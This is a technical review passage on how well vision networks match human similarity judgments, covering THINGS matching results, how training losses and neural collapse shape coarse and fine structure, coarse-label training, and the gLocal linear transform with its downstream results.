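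These scores are not strictly comparable with the others. For the vision networks, the researchers computed the choice from distances between vectors, whereas Gemini answered a question in words and may have used reasoning that its image vectors alone would not support. The researchers also told the models in the prompt that the images "show different things", which is misleading for three photographs of one class and may have lowered the fine-grained scores. Both models are now old, and newer ones could do better at either scale.

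### Matching objects without their names

Takahashi and colleagues reached a different conclusion about scale. They compared 27 networks with the THINGS judgments. Three were untrained, and the other 24 had learned from labels, from images alone, from images and then labels, or from matching images to captions using a method called CLIP.

RSA showed little difference between most networks trained in different ways. The correlation with people was about 0.4 for networks trained with labels and for most trained on images alone, about 0.45 for most trained both ways, and about 0.5 for CLIP. The main exception was MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image. Its correlation was only 0.1, or 0.25 when it was also trained with labels.

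Gromov-Wasserstein matching, which pairs objects using only the distances between them, separated the groups much more clearly. The results depend heavily on whether one uses the lowest-cost plan or the most accurate of the 500 plans, which only someone who knows the correct matches can identify.

| Networks | Objects, lowest-cost | Objects, best of 500 | Categories, lowest-cost | Categories, best of 500 |
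|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | About 20% for three networks, chance for most others | About 10% or more for most | About 50% for the same three | Over 40% for most |
| Labels, with or without earlier training on images alone | About 10% for a few, chance for most | About 10% for most | Over 40% for a few | Over 40% for most |
| Images alone | Chance | At most 1.46% | Chance (about 15%) | About 25%, but chance for MAE |

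Among the lowest-cost results, the best network was a CLIP model, which matched 26.2 per cent of the 1,854 objects to themselves. Coarse structure alone can produce only 1 or 2 per cent, so this rate is good evidence of shared fine structure. The model's incorrect matches were often objects similar in meaning to the correct ones. SimCLRv2, a network trained on images alone, matched none.

Takahashi and colleagues treat the 1.46 per cent in the third row, or 27 correctly matched objects, as chance. But the best of 500 random matchings would usually get only about five or six right, so this network, trained on a billion Instagram images, may capture a little of the finer structure. Its score is still far below the 10 per cent that most networks trained with labels or captions reached.

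Despite their low category rates, most networks trained on images alone have vectors that cluster into groups much like the human categories. These are the contrastive networks, which learn to give similar vectors to two altered copies of one image and dissimilar vectors to different images. The clusters from MAE fit the human categories poorly.

The researchers argue from these results that networks need linguistic information, which they take to include labels, to acquire fine-grained human-like structure. The limitations they acknowledge weaken this argument, because the networks also differed in architecture and training images, and the matching was too demanding for a larger comparison. They also suggest that people judge THINGS triplets mainly by meaning, which would favour networks trained with words.

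### How both claims can hold

In Levels, the two DINO networks, which learned from images alone, agree best with people on fine-grained triplets. This does not necessarily contradict Takahashi and colleagues, who tested 27 other networks, none of them DINO, on a different kind of fine structure. To match a wolf in THINGS, a network has to place it relative to hundreds of other concepts as people do, whereas a fine-grained triplet in Levels shows three wolves. Posture, colour and setting can decide the comparison between wolves, and a network can learn those from images without any words.

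Networks trained without language can also agree relatively well with people on THINGS. In the odd-one-out task, Muttenthaler and colleagues measured agreement of 51.24 per cent for DINOv2 and 46.75 per cent for DINOv1, compared with 43.20 per cent for SigLIP ViT-B and 34.84 to 39.28 per cent for the three ViTs trained with labels. The type of training therefore matters, but dividing networks into those trained with and without language does not fit both sets of results.

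"Coarse" also has two senses here. Clustering tests whether a network puts animals with animals and vehicles with vehicles. A coarse triplet in Levels more often tests how different groups relate, for example whether a lorry is closer to a dog or to a banana. A network can form these groups but arrange them differently from people. This would explain why contrastive networks can have recognisable human categories while many networks score poorly on coarse triplets. The RSA results fit this too, because nearly all pairs in THINGS come from different categories, so a correlation of only 0.4 or 0.5 probably means that even the broad arrangement only partly matches people's.

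The claim that networks recover categories but miss fine detail is strongest for the contrastive networks, whose clusters resemble human categories even though almost none of their objects match. The claim is weaker for CLIP, which matches about 50 per cent of objects to the right category. This rate cannot be lower than the rate of exact matches over the same objects, because a wolf matched to a wolf is also an animal matched to an animal. A gap between the two rates therefore does not show that fine structure is missing. For the best CLIP network, very roughly half of the objects matched to the right category were also matched to the right object.

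The opposite claim, that networks preserve local structure and lose global structure, is true of most networks if "local" means putting photographs of one class together. Apart from CapPa, every network in the Levels table gets at least 81 per cent of class-boundary triplets right. If "local" means how images are arranged within a class, the claim is true only in a relative sense, because most networks are further from people on coarse comparisons than on fine ones but fall well short on both. Muttenthaler and colleagues make the stronger claim in their introduction that networks capture this structure well, but among the networks they tested, only DINOv1's fine-grained scores fit that claim.

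Neither Levels nor THINGS can test their example of dog breeds, and Peterson et al.'s animal set contains no dogs.

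## How training shapes coarse and fine structure

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers its layers multiply by, to lower a loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The usual losses contain no term for whether the network should represent dogs as more similar to wolves than to lorries. If a network has such structure, it comes from the images, the labels or the way the network processes them.

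### Classification

A network that learns from labels ends in a linear classifier, which has a weight vector w and a constant b for each class. The score for class c is w_c · h + b_c, where h is the image's vector from the penultimate layer, the last one before the classifier. For an image whose correct class is y, the cross-entropy loss is:

L = −log( exp(w_y · h + b_y) / Σ_c exp(w_c · h + b_c) )

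The loss is low when the correct class scores well above the others. Take three classes, and suppose that all images of a class have the same vector and that the constants are zero. Here are two possible networks:

| | Network A: vector | Network A: weights | Network B: vector | Network B: weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0, 0) | (5, −6.67, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (5, −6.67, 0) |
| Wolf | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0, 8.33, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 5) |
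| Lorry | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 5) | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0, 8.33, 0) |

In both networks the correct class scores 5 and the other two score 0, so both have a loss of log(1 + 2e⁻⁵), or about 0.013. But the pair with a cosine of 0.8 is dog and wolf in network A, and dog and lorry in network B. The odd one out would therefore be the lorry in A and the wolf in B. Muttenthaler and colleagues make the same point in their 2023 paper, where their example is that the loss does not directly push tabby cats closer to other breeds of cat than to raccoons.

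The classification loss also doesn't determine how the network arranges images within a class. It falls as each dachshund image's score for *dachshund* rises relative to its scores for other classes, whether the network orders the dachshunds by posture or by lighting.

### Contrastive learning

A contrastive loss compares an image with an altered copy of itself, or with its caption in networks such as CLIP, and with a batch of different images. A common form is:

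L = −log( exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ)) )

Here s₊ is the cosine with the matching copy, sₖ is the cosine with a different image k, and τ is a small positive number called the temperature. Suppose the image shows a dog, its copy has a cosine of 0.9 with it, τ is 0.1, and the batch contains one wolf and one lorry:

| Cosine with wolf | Cosine with lorry | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.0010 |
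| 0 | 0.2 | 0.0010 |
| 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.0009 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.31 |

Swapping the wolf and the lorry doesn't change the loss, and moving the lorry much further from the dog hardly lowers it. Only an image close to the dog has a large effect. So the loss controls which images are neighbours but has little influence on how distant groups are arranged.

When a network learns without captions, two photographs of dogs count as different images, and the loss pushes their vectors apart just as it would for a dog and a lorry. If dogs still end up together, it is because the network computes similar vectors for images that look similar. Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute the broad structure that networks acquire to a mixture of visual similarity and inductive biases, which are tendencies built into the network and its training.

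### Neural collapse

Networks trained with labels often settle into one particular arrangement. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks on seven image sets, including ImageNet, and continued long after the networks had stopped making errors on their training images. Two changes in the penultimate layer matter most for similarity. The variation among images of the same class shrinks towards zero, and the class means (the average vector of each class) move towards equal distances from one another. With C classes, and after subtracting the overall mean, the cosine between any two class means approaches:

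−1/(C − 1)

A fully collapsed network would place all class means equally far apart, so dachshunds would be as far from terriers as from lorries. The cosine between any two class means, measured from the mean of all classes, would be −0.5 for three classes (an angle of 120 degrees) and about −0.001 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet (almost a right angle).

One possible reason for the even spacing is weight decay, a penalty on large weights that Papyan and colleagues used in all their networks. In networks A and B, the squared classifier weights add up to about 164. If the three class vectors were 120 degrees apart, a sum of only 33 would give the same gap of 5 between the correct score and the others.

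If collapse were complete, the class-boundary triplets in Levels would be easy for a network, because two of the three images would have the same vector. The network could only guess on coarse triplets, because all three classes would be equally far apart, and on fine-grained triplets, because all three images would have the same vector. This is an inference, because Papyan and colleagues did not compare their networks with people.

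ViT-L comes close to this pattern. ViT-B fits less well because its fine-grained score is higher, and ResNet-50 fits poorly because it scores well above chance on both coarse and fine-grained triplets. The two DINO networks, which were trained without labels, score almost as high as ViT-L on class-boundary triplets and far higher on the other two kinds. A high class-boundary score alone therefore does not indicate collapse.

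The prediction also depends on the collapse being complete. Odd-one-out choices depend only on which cosine is highest, so tiny but consistent differences can still decide every triplet. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, showed that the remaining differences can carry a lot of information. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, merged the classes in pairs and trained a network on the five resulting labels. The vectors appeared to collapse into five groups, but clustering them still recovered the original ten classes. Papyan and colleagues measured the shrinking variation on training images, and vectors for new images may vary more. Neural collapse is a plausible reason for ViT-L's weak scores, but it does not predict how a partly collapsed network will score.

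### Broad distinctions first

Another theory predicts that networks should learn coarse structure well. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied networks that learn the properties of items, for example that a canary can fly. Their network multiplies its input by two weight matrices in turn:

ŷ = W₂W₁x

The input x identifies the item, and ŷ is the list of predicted properties. The following table extends their example of four living things:

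| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition splits this table into a sum of simple patterns called modes:

Σ_α s_α u_α v_αᵀ

Each mode α pairs a contrast between items, v_α, with the properties that go with it, u_α. The singular value s_α measures the mode's strength. The strongest mode covers what all four items have in common and has a singular value of √7 (about 2.65). The animal–plant contrast is second, with √3 (about 1.73), and the canary–salmon and oak–rose contrasts each have a value of 1. The animal–plant contrast is stronger than the canary–salmon contrast because it involves all four items and the properties they share within each group, rather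 than only flying and swimming.

If the weights start near zero, so that each mode begins with a small strength ε, the time the network takes to learn a mode is approximately:

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

Here τ is a time scale, not the temperature in the contrastive loss. With ε = 0.001, the network learns animals against plants after 4.3τ and canary against salmon after 6.9τ. This order depends on having two layers. Each layer's weights grow faster when the other layer's weights are larger, so learning of a strong mode accelerates. With a single layer, the learning time is τ ln(s/ε), and the network learns both distinctions almost together (7.5τ and 6.9τ).

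The finished network also keeps the broad grouping. In its middle layer, item i has the coordinate √s_α v_αᵢ for each mode α, which gives a cosine of 0.37 between canary and salmon and 0.14 between canary and oak. No label in the training data identified canaries and salmon as animals. Saxe and colleagues also proved that broader distinctions have larger singular values when the data come from a branching tree, in which each item inherits its ancestors' properties with occasional changes.

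The two theories differ in what the network has to predict. A canary and a salmon share some properties, but ImageNet's labels for dachshund and terrier have no more in common than those for dachshund and lorry. If the seven properties in the table were replaced with the four names, every singular value would be 1 and the network would learn all the distinctions at the same time. A hierarchy could then come only from similarities between the images, which the derivation leaves out by assuming nearly uncorrelated inputs. This suggests, again as an inference, that networks trained with class labels should learn a broad category well when its members look alike. That would fit ViT-B's tendency to place lizards near plants of similar colour and texture.

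Saxe and colleagues describe what a network learns first, whereas neural collapse sets in late in training, so a network could acquire coarse structure and then lose some of it. Scoring one network on coarse triplets throughout its training would show whether this happens, but neither study included this test.

### Loss and data matter more than size

*Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared a wide range of ready-made networks with the first 1.46 million THINGS choices. A network's ImageNet accuracy correlated with its agreement with people at only 0.099. The researchers also compared networks that differed in one respect. Versions of ResNet-50 trained with different losses varied considerably in their agreement with people. Different architectures trained with the same loss agreed with people to about the same degree, although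 their ImageNet accuracy varied a lot. The number of weights made no visible difference. Results were similar for two other sets of human judgments, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen.

The contrastive networks SimCLR and MoCo-v2 agreed with people better than Barlow Twins, SwAV and VICReg did, despite being less accurate on ImageNet. The latter three learn by matching copies of the same image, without pushing different images apart. Pushing different images apart therefore seems to help with coarse structure, even though the contrastive loss hardly constrains large distances.

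For networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy, the class scores matched human choices better than the penultimate-layer vectors did. This may be because the loss constrains the scores more tightly than the vectors. In the dog, wolf and lorry example, networks A and B have identical scores but different vectors.

Networks trained on captioned images or on very large labelled collections agreed with people best, most clearly after a linear correction of their vectors. Although the caption collections ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, the corrected networks all scored between 60 and 61.5 per cent. EcoSet, an image collection designed partly to bring networks closer to human perception, gave worse agreement than ImageNet. These results come from networks from 2022 or earlier, and they concern coarse structure almost exclusively because THINGS triplets rarely stay within one category.

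### Training on eight classes

Ready-made networks usually differ in several ways at once, but in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner changed only the labels. They took an existing network, such as CLIP, and computed the principal components of its vectors for 1.26 million ImageNet photographs. Splitting the photographs at the median of the first component gave two classes. Splitting them at the median of the second as well gave four, and so on up to 64. For CLIP, the first component separated natural objects from artefacts, and the second separated big cats from fruit on branches.

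They then trained new networks from scratch on these labels, without copying any weights from the source network. Most were modelled on AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The comparison networks had the same design and training but learned the 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes.

Mehta and Bonner used RSA on the THINGS dataset to measure how closely networks agreed with people. They chose the best layer using 370 concepts and computed the score on the other 1,484. The network trained on eight CLIP-derived classes scored higher than its 1,000-class counterpart and every ready-made network in the comparison, including DINOv3 and CLIP itself. The ready-made networks also differed in training data and method, and the researchers did not test those comparisons statistically.

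The advantage of coarse labels over 1,000 classes also appeared with ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and ViT-B/16, although each condition had only one network and the ViT was evaluated after 20 epochs of a schedule planned for 90. Coarse labels derived from AlexNet, DINOv3 or a supervised ViT also improved agreement with people, except that the two- and four-class labels from DINOv3 gave no significant gain. Networks trained on only 10,000 photographs with coarse labels agreed with people better than a 1,000-class network trained on about a million.

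An eight-class label gives a network at most three bits of information per photograph, but CLIP's knowledge, gained from a huge number of captions, went into drawing the class boundaries. Several controls tested how much the boundaries matter:

- **Pixel labels.** Splitting the photographs by the principal components of their raw pixels produced networks that matched responses in higher visual areas of the brain less well than an untrained network did.
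- **Handcrafted labels.** Eight classes based on natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor beat 1,000 classes on THINGS but fell slightly short of the CLIP-derived labels.
- **WordNet labels.** Broad categories from the noun hierarchy beat 1,000 classes on THINGS once there were at least ten of them.
- **Fewer components.** Reducing the 1,000-class network's vectors to their largest principal components did not raise its agreement to the level of a coarse-trained network.

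The effect also appears with handcrafted and WordNet labels, so it does not depend on CLIP. The results with pixel labels suggest that having few classes is not enough unless the classes are based on something more meaningful than brightness and colour.

### What the 82 per cent measures

Mehta and Bonner also scored each concept separately, and the eight-class network did better than the 1,000-class network on 82 per cent of them. Average scores rose in all ten groups of concepts, most for living things and least for body parts and clothing. These scores cannot establish that coarse training improves fine structure as well as coarse structure.

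The score for a concept is the rank correlation between its row in the network's table and its row in the human table. The row for *wolf* contains its distances to all 1,853 other concepts. Even if all 205 living things count as one category, only 204 of those distances, or 11 per cent, are within it. The rest are distances to things like furniture and food.

In the invented set of three animals and three vehicles, the rank correlation for the horse's row is 0.88 even though the model reverses people's order within each category. The 82 per cent is therefore evidence only that the improvement in broad structure is widespread.

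The coarse gain may arise because a label that covers many kinds of animal trains the network to represent them similarly, whereas 1,000 separate labels train it to keep them apart. Yang and colleagues found with CIFAR-10 that merging classes need not destroy the finer distinctions. They could recover the original classes by clustering, but this does not show that the classes are arranged as people would arrange them. Mehta and Bonner note that recognising finer categories requires more learning than a handful of broad classes can provide, and suggest training on coarse labels first and finer ones later.

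### Coarser labels and comparisons among animals

An older experiment comes closer to testing structure within a category. Peterson, Soulos and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels*, compared a version of Inception v3 trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes with one trained on 308 basic-level labels, such as *dog* instead of separate breeds. They used the earlier human ratings of 120 animal photographs, so every comparison was between two animals. Similarities from the network trained on basic-level labels accounted for 57 per cent of the variation in the human ratings, compared with 38 per cent for the network trained on the finer labels.

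Retraining only the last block of the fine-label network with basic labels also gave 57 per cent, while the reverse order gave 41 per cent. Training with basic labels produced a division between natural and artificial things that was not in the labels. Dogs formed a third branch because they make up over a tenth of ImageNet.

This result is better evidence that coarser labels can improve comparisons within a superordinate category than the per-concept scores are, but the animals ranged widely, so we can't draw conclusions about individual breeds from it. The comparison was also imperfect because the researchers trained the basic-level network themselves but used a ready-made fine-label network. They note that a different network trained on fine labels had earlier scored about the same as their basic-level one.

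### The case for fine labels

Some studies favour finer labels, but they measure classification accuracy, which can improve without any change in agreement with people. Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, trained small networks on either two broad classes or the subclasses within them, and tested both groups of networks on the broad task. Fine labels tended to help when the network had many weights relative to the number of training images, because they reduced overfitting. With more images or a smaller network, coarse labels did better because learning the extra distinctions interfered with the broad task.

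The benefit of fine labels also depended on how the classes were grouped. Fine labels never did better than coarse ones when the task was to separate cats and dogs from cars and trucks, since wheels or paws are enough to decide the answer. They consistently did better when cats and trucks had to be separated from dogs and cars, because a network needs to tell cats from dogs to solve that task. Pirovano and colleagues call the first case high boundary redundancy, meaning that the boundaries between subclasses are mostly unnecessary for the broad task. The broad categories people use often have high boundary redundancy, so the finding is compatible with the success of coarse labels on THINGS.

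Fine labels also seem to work better when they subdivide the broad categories than when they cut across them. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) reports an experiment on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, with 11 broad classes as the target. Labels made by clustering the images within each broad class gave much lower error than labels made by clustering the whole collection, where a cluster could mix images from several broad classes. Extremely fine labels were harmful. Results therefore depend on more than the number of labels, and a network trained on many classes can keep its coarse structure if the classes follow the broad boundaries and the loss favors keeping related classes together.

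## Correcting global structure with a linear transformation

Researchers can also change a network's similarity structure after training by applying one linear transformation to every vector it produces. The gLocal ("global-local") transform, which Muttenthaler and colleagues introduced in 2023, was the first method designed to correct global structure in this way while keeping local structure, which here means that each image keeps the nearest neighbours it had in the original network. It was the forerunner of work that fine-tunes whole networks on human judgments.

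A linear transformation replaces each vector x with

x′ = Wx + t

W is a square matrix and t is a list of numbers added to every vector. For a CLIP network with 768 numbers per vector, W has 589,824 entries. The reweighting in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* used only the diagonal of such a matrix, but a full matrix can also mix features. Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020), in *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity*, argued for a full matrix because a classifier's individual features are arbitrary. The network could have used different mixtures of the same features, with its final layer undoing the difference.

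### The naive transform

The simplest version, which Muttenthaler and colleagues call the naive transform, only tries to predict the THINGS choices. Suppose a person picks image k as the odd one out, which leaves i and j as the most similar pair. If sᵢⱼ is the inner product of the transformed vectors for i and j, the loss for this choice is:

−log( exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ)) )

It is low when the pair that the person left together is clearly the most similar. Averaging over all choices gives L_global, and the naive transform minimises

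L_global + λ‖W‖²

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W and λ sets how much that sum counts. Without this penalty, the fit could use its half a million entries to match accidental features of the images. The researchers also tested each transform on THINGS objects that they had left out of the fitting.

The penalty guards against overfitting, but neither term favours a W that preserves the original vectors. In the invented network, the dog is (4, 3, 0), the wolf (3, 4, 0), the fox (5, 0, 0) and the lorry (0, 3, 4). If W replaces each of the first two numbers with their average, the dog and the wolf both become (3.5, 3.5, 0), the fox becomes (2.5, 2.5, 0) and the lorry (1.5, 1.5, 4). The three animal vectors now point in the same direction, with a cosine of 1 between any two, so the differences in similarity among them are lost. Yet the average loss over the three triplets with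 two animals and the lorry falls from 0.016 to 0.0006. The penalty also falls, because the squared entries of this W add up to 2, compared with 3 for the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged.

Something similar happens in a CLIP network, where the naive transform reduced the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between an otter and a warthog from 0.305 to 0.006. When Muttenthaler and colleagues looked at the nearest neighbours of individual photographs, the transform seemed to have kept only meaning and discarded pose, colour, the number of objects and everything else. The THINGS choices, which are mostly between broad categories, rarely depend on such properties.

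### The global transform

The global transform keeps the same loss but changes the penalty:

L_global + λ‖W − mI‖²

Here I is the identity matrix and m is the average of the diagonal entries of W. The penalty adds the squares of the off-diagonal entries, which mix features, to the squared differences between the diagonal entries and their average. It is zero only when W multiplies every vector by the same number, which leaves all the cosines unchanged if t is zero. In the invented example, the matrix that merges the animals now has a penalty of 0.67, and the identity matrix has a penalty of zero.

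A very large λ brings back the original network, including its poor coarse structure, while a small λ allows the fit to human choices to rearrange everything more freely. The penalty also depends only on the entries of W, not on where images lie, so two changes to W of the same size can affect neighbours very differently, depending on whether many images differ along the directions that W alters.

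### The contrastive term in gLocal

The gLocal transform adds a term that checks the neighbours directly, using ImageNet photographs. For each photograph i, it turns the cosines with the other photographs into a set of weights that add up to 1:

pᵢⱼ = exp(cᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(cᵢₖ/τ)

The sum leaves out photograph i itself, cᵢⱼ is the original cosine and τ is a temperature, as in contrastive learning. The nearest photographs get the largest weights. The same formula applied to the transformed vectors gives new weights qᵢⱼ, and the added term compares the two sets:

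L_local = −average of pᵢⱼ log qᵢⱼ

This term is lowest when the new weights equal the old ones. In the invented network, with τ at 0.1, the dog's original weights are 0.83 for the wolf and 0.17 for the fox. After the transformation that merges the animals, both weights are 0.50, and the dog's share of the loss rises from 0.47 to 0.71. The lorry barely affects the result because its weight is about 0.002 in both cases. The term therefore discourages changes among close neighbours but leaves distant groups fairly free to move, as the method requires.

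The full objective is:

(1 − α) L_global + α L_local + λ‖W − mI‖²

A larger α puts more weight on the original neighbours and less on human choices. Muttenthaler and colleagues tried a grid of values for α and λ and kept the combination that best predicted human choices. For the two CLIP networks trained on OpenAI's captioned images, both values were 0.1.

### Changes to neighbours and categories

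Muttenthaler and colleagues tested local structure by checking whether each ImageNet photograph kept its nearest neighbour in a CLIP network after each transform. It did for 76.3 per cent of the photographs with gLocal, 73.7 per cent with the global transform and 12.2 per cent with the naive one. Nearly all of gLocal's improvement over the naive transform therefore comes from the changed penalty, and the contrastive term adds less than three percentage points.

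In a CKA comparison of the larger structure, gLocal and the global transform were closer to the naive transform than to the original network, both on the full vectors and on the ten largest principal components. On the other 758 components, they were closer to the original network. This fits the aim of changing global structure while preserving local structure.

The cosine distances between some THINGS objects make the change easier to see. Muttenthaler and colleagues selected these pairs because the naive transform changed them most:

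| Pair | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry and scrambled egg | 0.303 | 0.005 | 0.401 |
| Otter and warthog | 0.305 | 0.006 | 0.382 |
| Cat and traffic light | 0.285 | 1.379 | 0.982 |
| Handcuff and sugar cube | 0.273 | 1.308 | 0.904 |

In the original network, a cat was closer to a traffic light than an otter was to a warthog. Both transforms reverse this. The naive transform almost merges the otter and the warthog, while gLocal moves them slightly further apart and moves the cat and the traffic light much further apart.

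The two transforms produced nearly the same pattern of changes across whole categories (a correlation of 0.96), though the differences between pairs of categories were smaller under gLocal. The naive transform moved most superordinate categories away from one another, but it moved food and drink closer together, and it moved animals away from plants less than from any other category.

### Agreement with people

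These are the results for the larger CLIP network, ViT-L/14, trained on OpenAI's captioned images. The first row gives the percentage of correct odd-one-out choices, and the others give rank correlations with human similarities:

| Human judgments | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS, objects left out of the fitting | 46.71% | 60.13% | 60.05% |
| Ratings of image pairs | 0.260 | 0.688 | 0.688 |
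| On-screen arrangement, 144 images | 0.355 | 0.638 | 0.637 |
| On-screen arrangement, 118 images | 0.363 | 0.732 | 0.732 |

On THINGS, gLocal takes the network from about two fifths to nearly four fifths of the distance between guessing and the human agreement ceiling. The other three rows are a stricter test because they involve different images and tasks, and the researchers used none of these judgments to fit W. Muttenthaler and colleagues had already found in their 2022 comparison of networks that a transform much like the naive one generalized to the two arrangement sets.

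Preserving neighbours reduces agreement only slightly here. Two other CLIP networks gave similar results, and the largest loss relative to the naive transform was 0.029, on the ratings. But all four sets compare objects from different categories, so they show only that gLocal improves coarse agreement.

### Few-shot learning and anomaly detection

Muttenthaler and colleagues then tested whether the new structure made the vectors more useful. In few-shot learning, they trained a simple classifier on five labelled images per class. In anomaly detection, they gave the system images of one "normal" class and scored each new image by its average distance from the five nearest normal images. The anomaly figures below are the percentage chance that an anomalous image scores higher than a normal one, so guessing would give 50%. All figures are averages over several image sets.

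| CLIP network | Task | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, OpenAI captions | Few-shot | 53.05 | 41.20 | 55.01 |
| | Anomaly | 89.65 | 90.75 | 91.52 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI captions | Few-shot | 67.71 | 47.62 | 69.91 |
| | Anomaly | 90.16 | 92.79 | 95.19 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B captions | Few-shot | 71.10 | 50.71 | 72.27 |
| | Anomaly | 94.79 | 93.09 | 96.65 |

The naive transform cuts few-shot accuracy by 12 to 20 points, which is strong evidence that the fine detail it discards is useful. It does less harm in anomaly detection, where two of the three networks improved. Better coarse structure may outweigh some loss of detail there.

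The largest gains from gLocal came on tasks that depend on broad categories. In one few-shot test with 13 such categories, the test images came from subclasses absent from the training images, so a classifier might have to recognise one kind of animal after seeing only others. Accuracy for the ViT-L/14 with OpenAI captions rose from 65.34 to 71.94 per cent. On a similar anomaly test, in which the normal class also contained unfamiliar subclasses, the same network's score rose from 73.69 to 87.11. Gains were small on fine-grained datasets. The network's few-shot accuracy rose by 0.8 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and by 0.4 points on a set of textures. For both networks trained on LAION captions, accuracy fell slightly on these two datasets.

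The contrastive term made little difference on these tasks. Average scores for the global transform and gLocal differed by at most 0.6 points for every CLIP network, and the global transform scored higher in three of the eight comparisons. When Muttenthaler and colleagues later used a similar transform to build a teacher for other networks, they left out the contrastive term and found downstream performance just as good.

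### Reversed human choices

The gains might have come from the fitting procedure itself rather than from the human choices. To test this, Muttenthaler and colleagues made a "human-adversarial" set of triplets, replacing each person's choice with one of the other two images, picked at random. If someone had picked the lorry as the odd one out from a lorry, a dog and a wolf, the new answer was the dog or the wolf, so the lorry was paired with an animal. They then fitted gLocal to these answers with the same settings.

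For every CLIP network, the result was slightly worse than the original vectors on the downstream tasks and much worse than ordinary gLocal. The content of the choices clearly matters, so the fitting procedure alone cannot explain gLocal's improvement. But this does not show that the choices had to come from people. The adversarial answers contradict any sensible grouping of objects, so a transform fitted to WordNet categories might also have helped. The researchers did not test one.

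### Networks trained on ImageNet labels

The method did not consistently help four networks trained on ImageNet labels (AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50). All four improved on the few-shot test with 13 broad categories, where ResNet-50 gained almost ten points. But performance fell in 18 of the 24 few-shot comparisons overall, and in 35 of 36 on the main anomaly tests. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe these results as a lack of improvement, but some losses were large. ResNet-50, for example, fell from 98.27 to 89.87 on a test with broad categories of living things.

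They suggest that gLocal works only if a network already represents the concepts by which people organise objects, and that ImageNet networks may not. Later results from the same group suggest that the labels are a more likely cause than the images. Fitting a linear transformation to THINGS raised the score on that dataset from 46.75 to 56.80 per cent for DINOv1, which learned from ImageNet photographs without labels. ViT-B, which learned from ImageNet with labels, rose from 34.92 to only 45.47 per cent. Neural collapse would explain such a difference, since it removes relationships between classes that a linear transformation would need. But the two networks also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

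### Were the concepts already there?

Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude from the success with CLIP that its vectors already represented the concepts behind the broad human arrangement, but with the wrong weight. Their argument rests on the limits of a linear transformation, which can stretch, shrink, rotate and mix what is in a vector but cannot extract new information from the photograph. If a network had no information separating animals from vehicles, no W could separate them for new objects. W could still fit the training objects by accident, so the results on unseen objects and on other sets of judgments are essential to the argument.

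They offer two explanations for why training on hundreds of millions of captioned images had not produced this arrangement. Captions may contain too little information about how distant concepts relate. Or the captions may contain enough information, but the contrastive loss fails to use it because the loss constrains only nearby images. In that case, the network's global structure might partly be left over from its random initial weights.

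The 2022 comparison provides more direct evidence. Muttenthaler and colleagues used VICE, a statistical model that describes each THINGS object by 45 dimensions inferred from people's choices. They then used linear regression to predict each dimension from the networks' vectors. For most networks, the dimensions that matter most to human choices had an R² above 0.7, but predictions got worse for the less important ones. Concepts related to food and animals were easy to recover, while those related to sport and royalty were hard, especially in ImageNet networks. So a network may represent some human concepts more weakly than others.

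A good fit may not identify the underlying representation. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) fitted a full matrix to THINGS for each of 20 networks, using the same penalty as the global transform. Several networks came close to the human ceiling, and none was significantly better than all the others. They then generated a set of artificial choices from each fitted network and fitted all 20 original networks to each set. If a good fit identified the underlying representation, the network that generated the choices should have predicted them best. Even with 4.2 million triplets, it did so in fewer than 80 per cent of the simulations, where chance was 5 per cent.

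Networks were harder to identify when the matrix had changed their similarity structure a lot. Restricting the matrix made the networks easier to identify but worsened predictions of human choices. Avitan and Golan tested predictions on images left out of the fitting, so overfitting does not explain the result. Quite different networks can each contain enough information for a matrix to produce similar, human-like choices.

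This does not affect the claim about information, since the fit can generalise only if the network contains that information. It weakens any further claim that the network was organised around human concepts before the transformation. "Wrongly weighted" is also a loose description, because a full matrix can construct a human dimension by combining many features, none of which corresponds to it.

### Fine-grained judgments

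L_local preserves the network's own neighbours and uses no human judgments, so it does not make the network's fine-grained judgments more human. If the original network arranges dachshunds by lighting while people go by posture, L_local rewards gLocal for keeping the arrangement by lighting.

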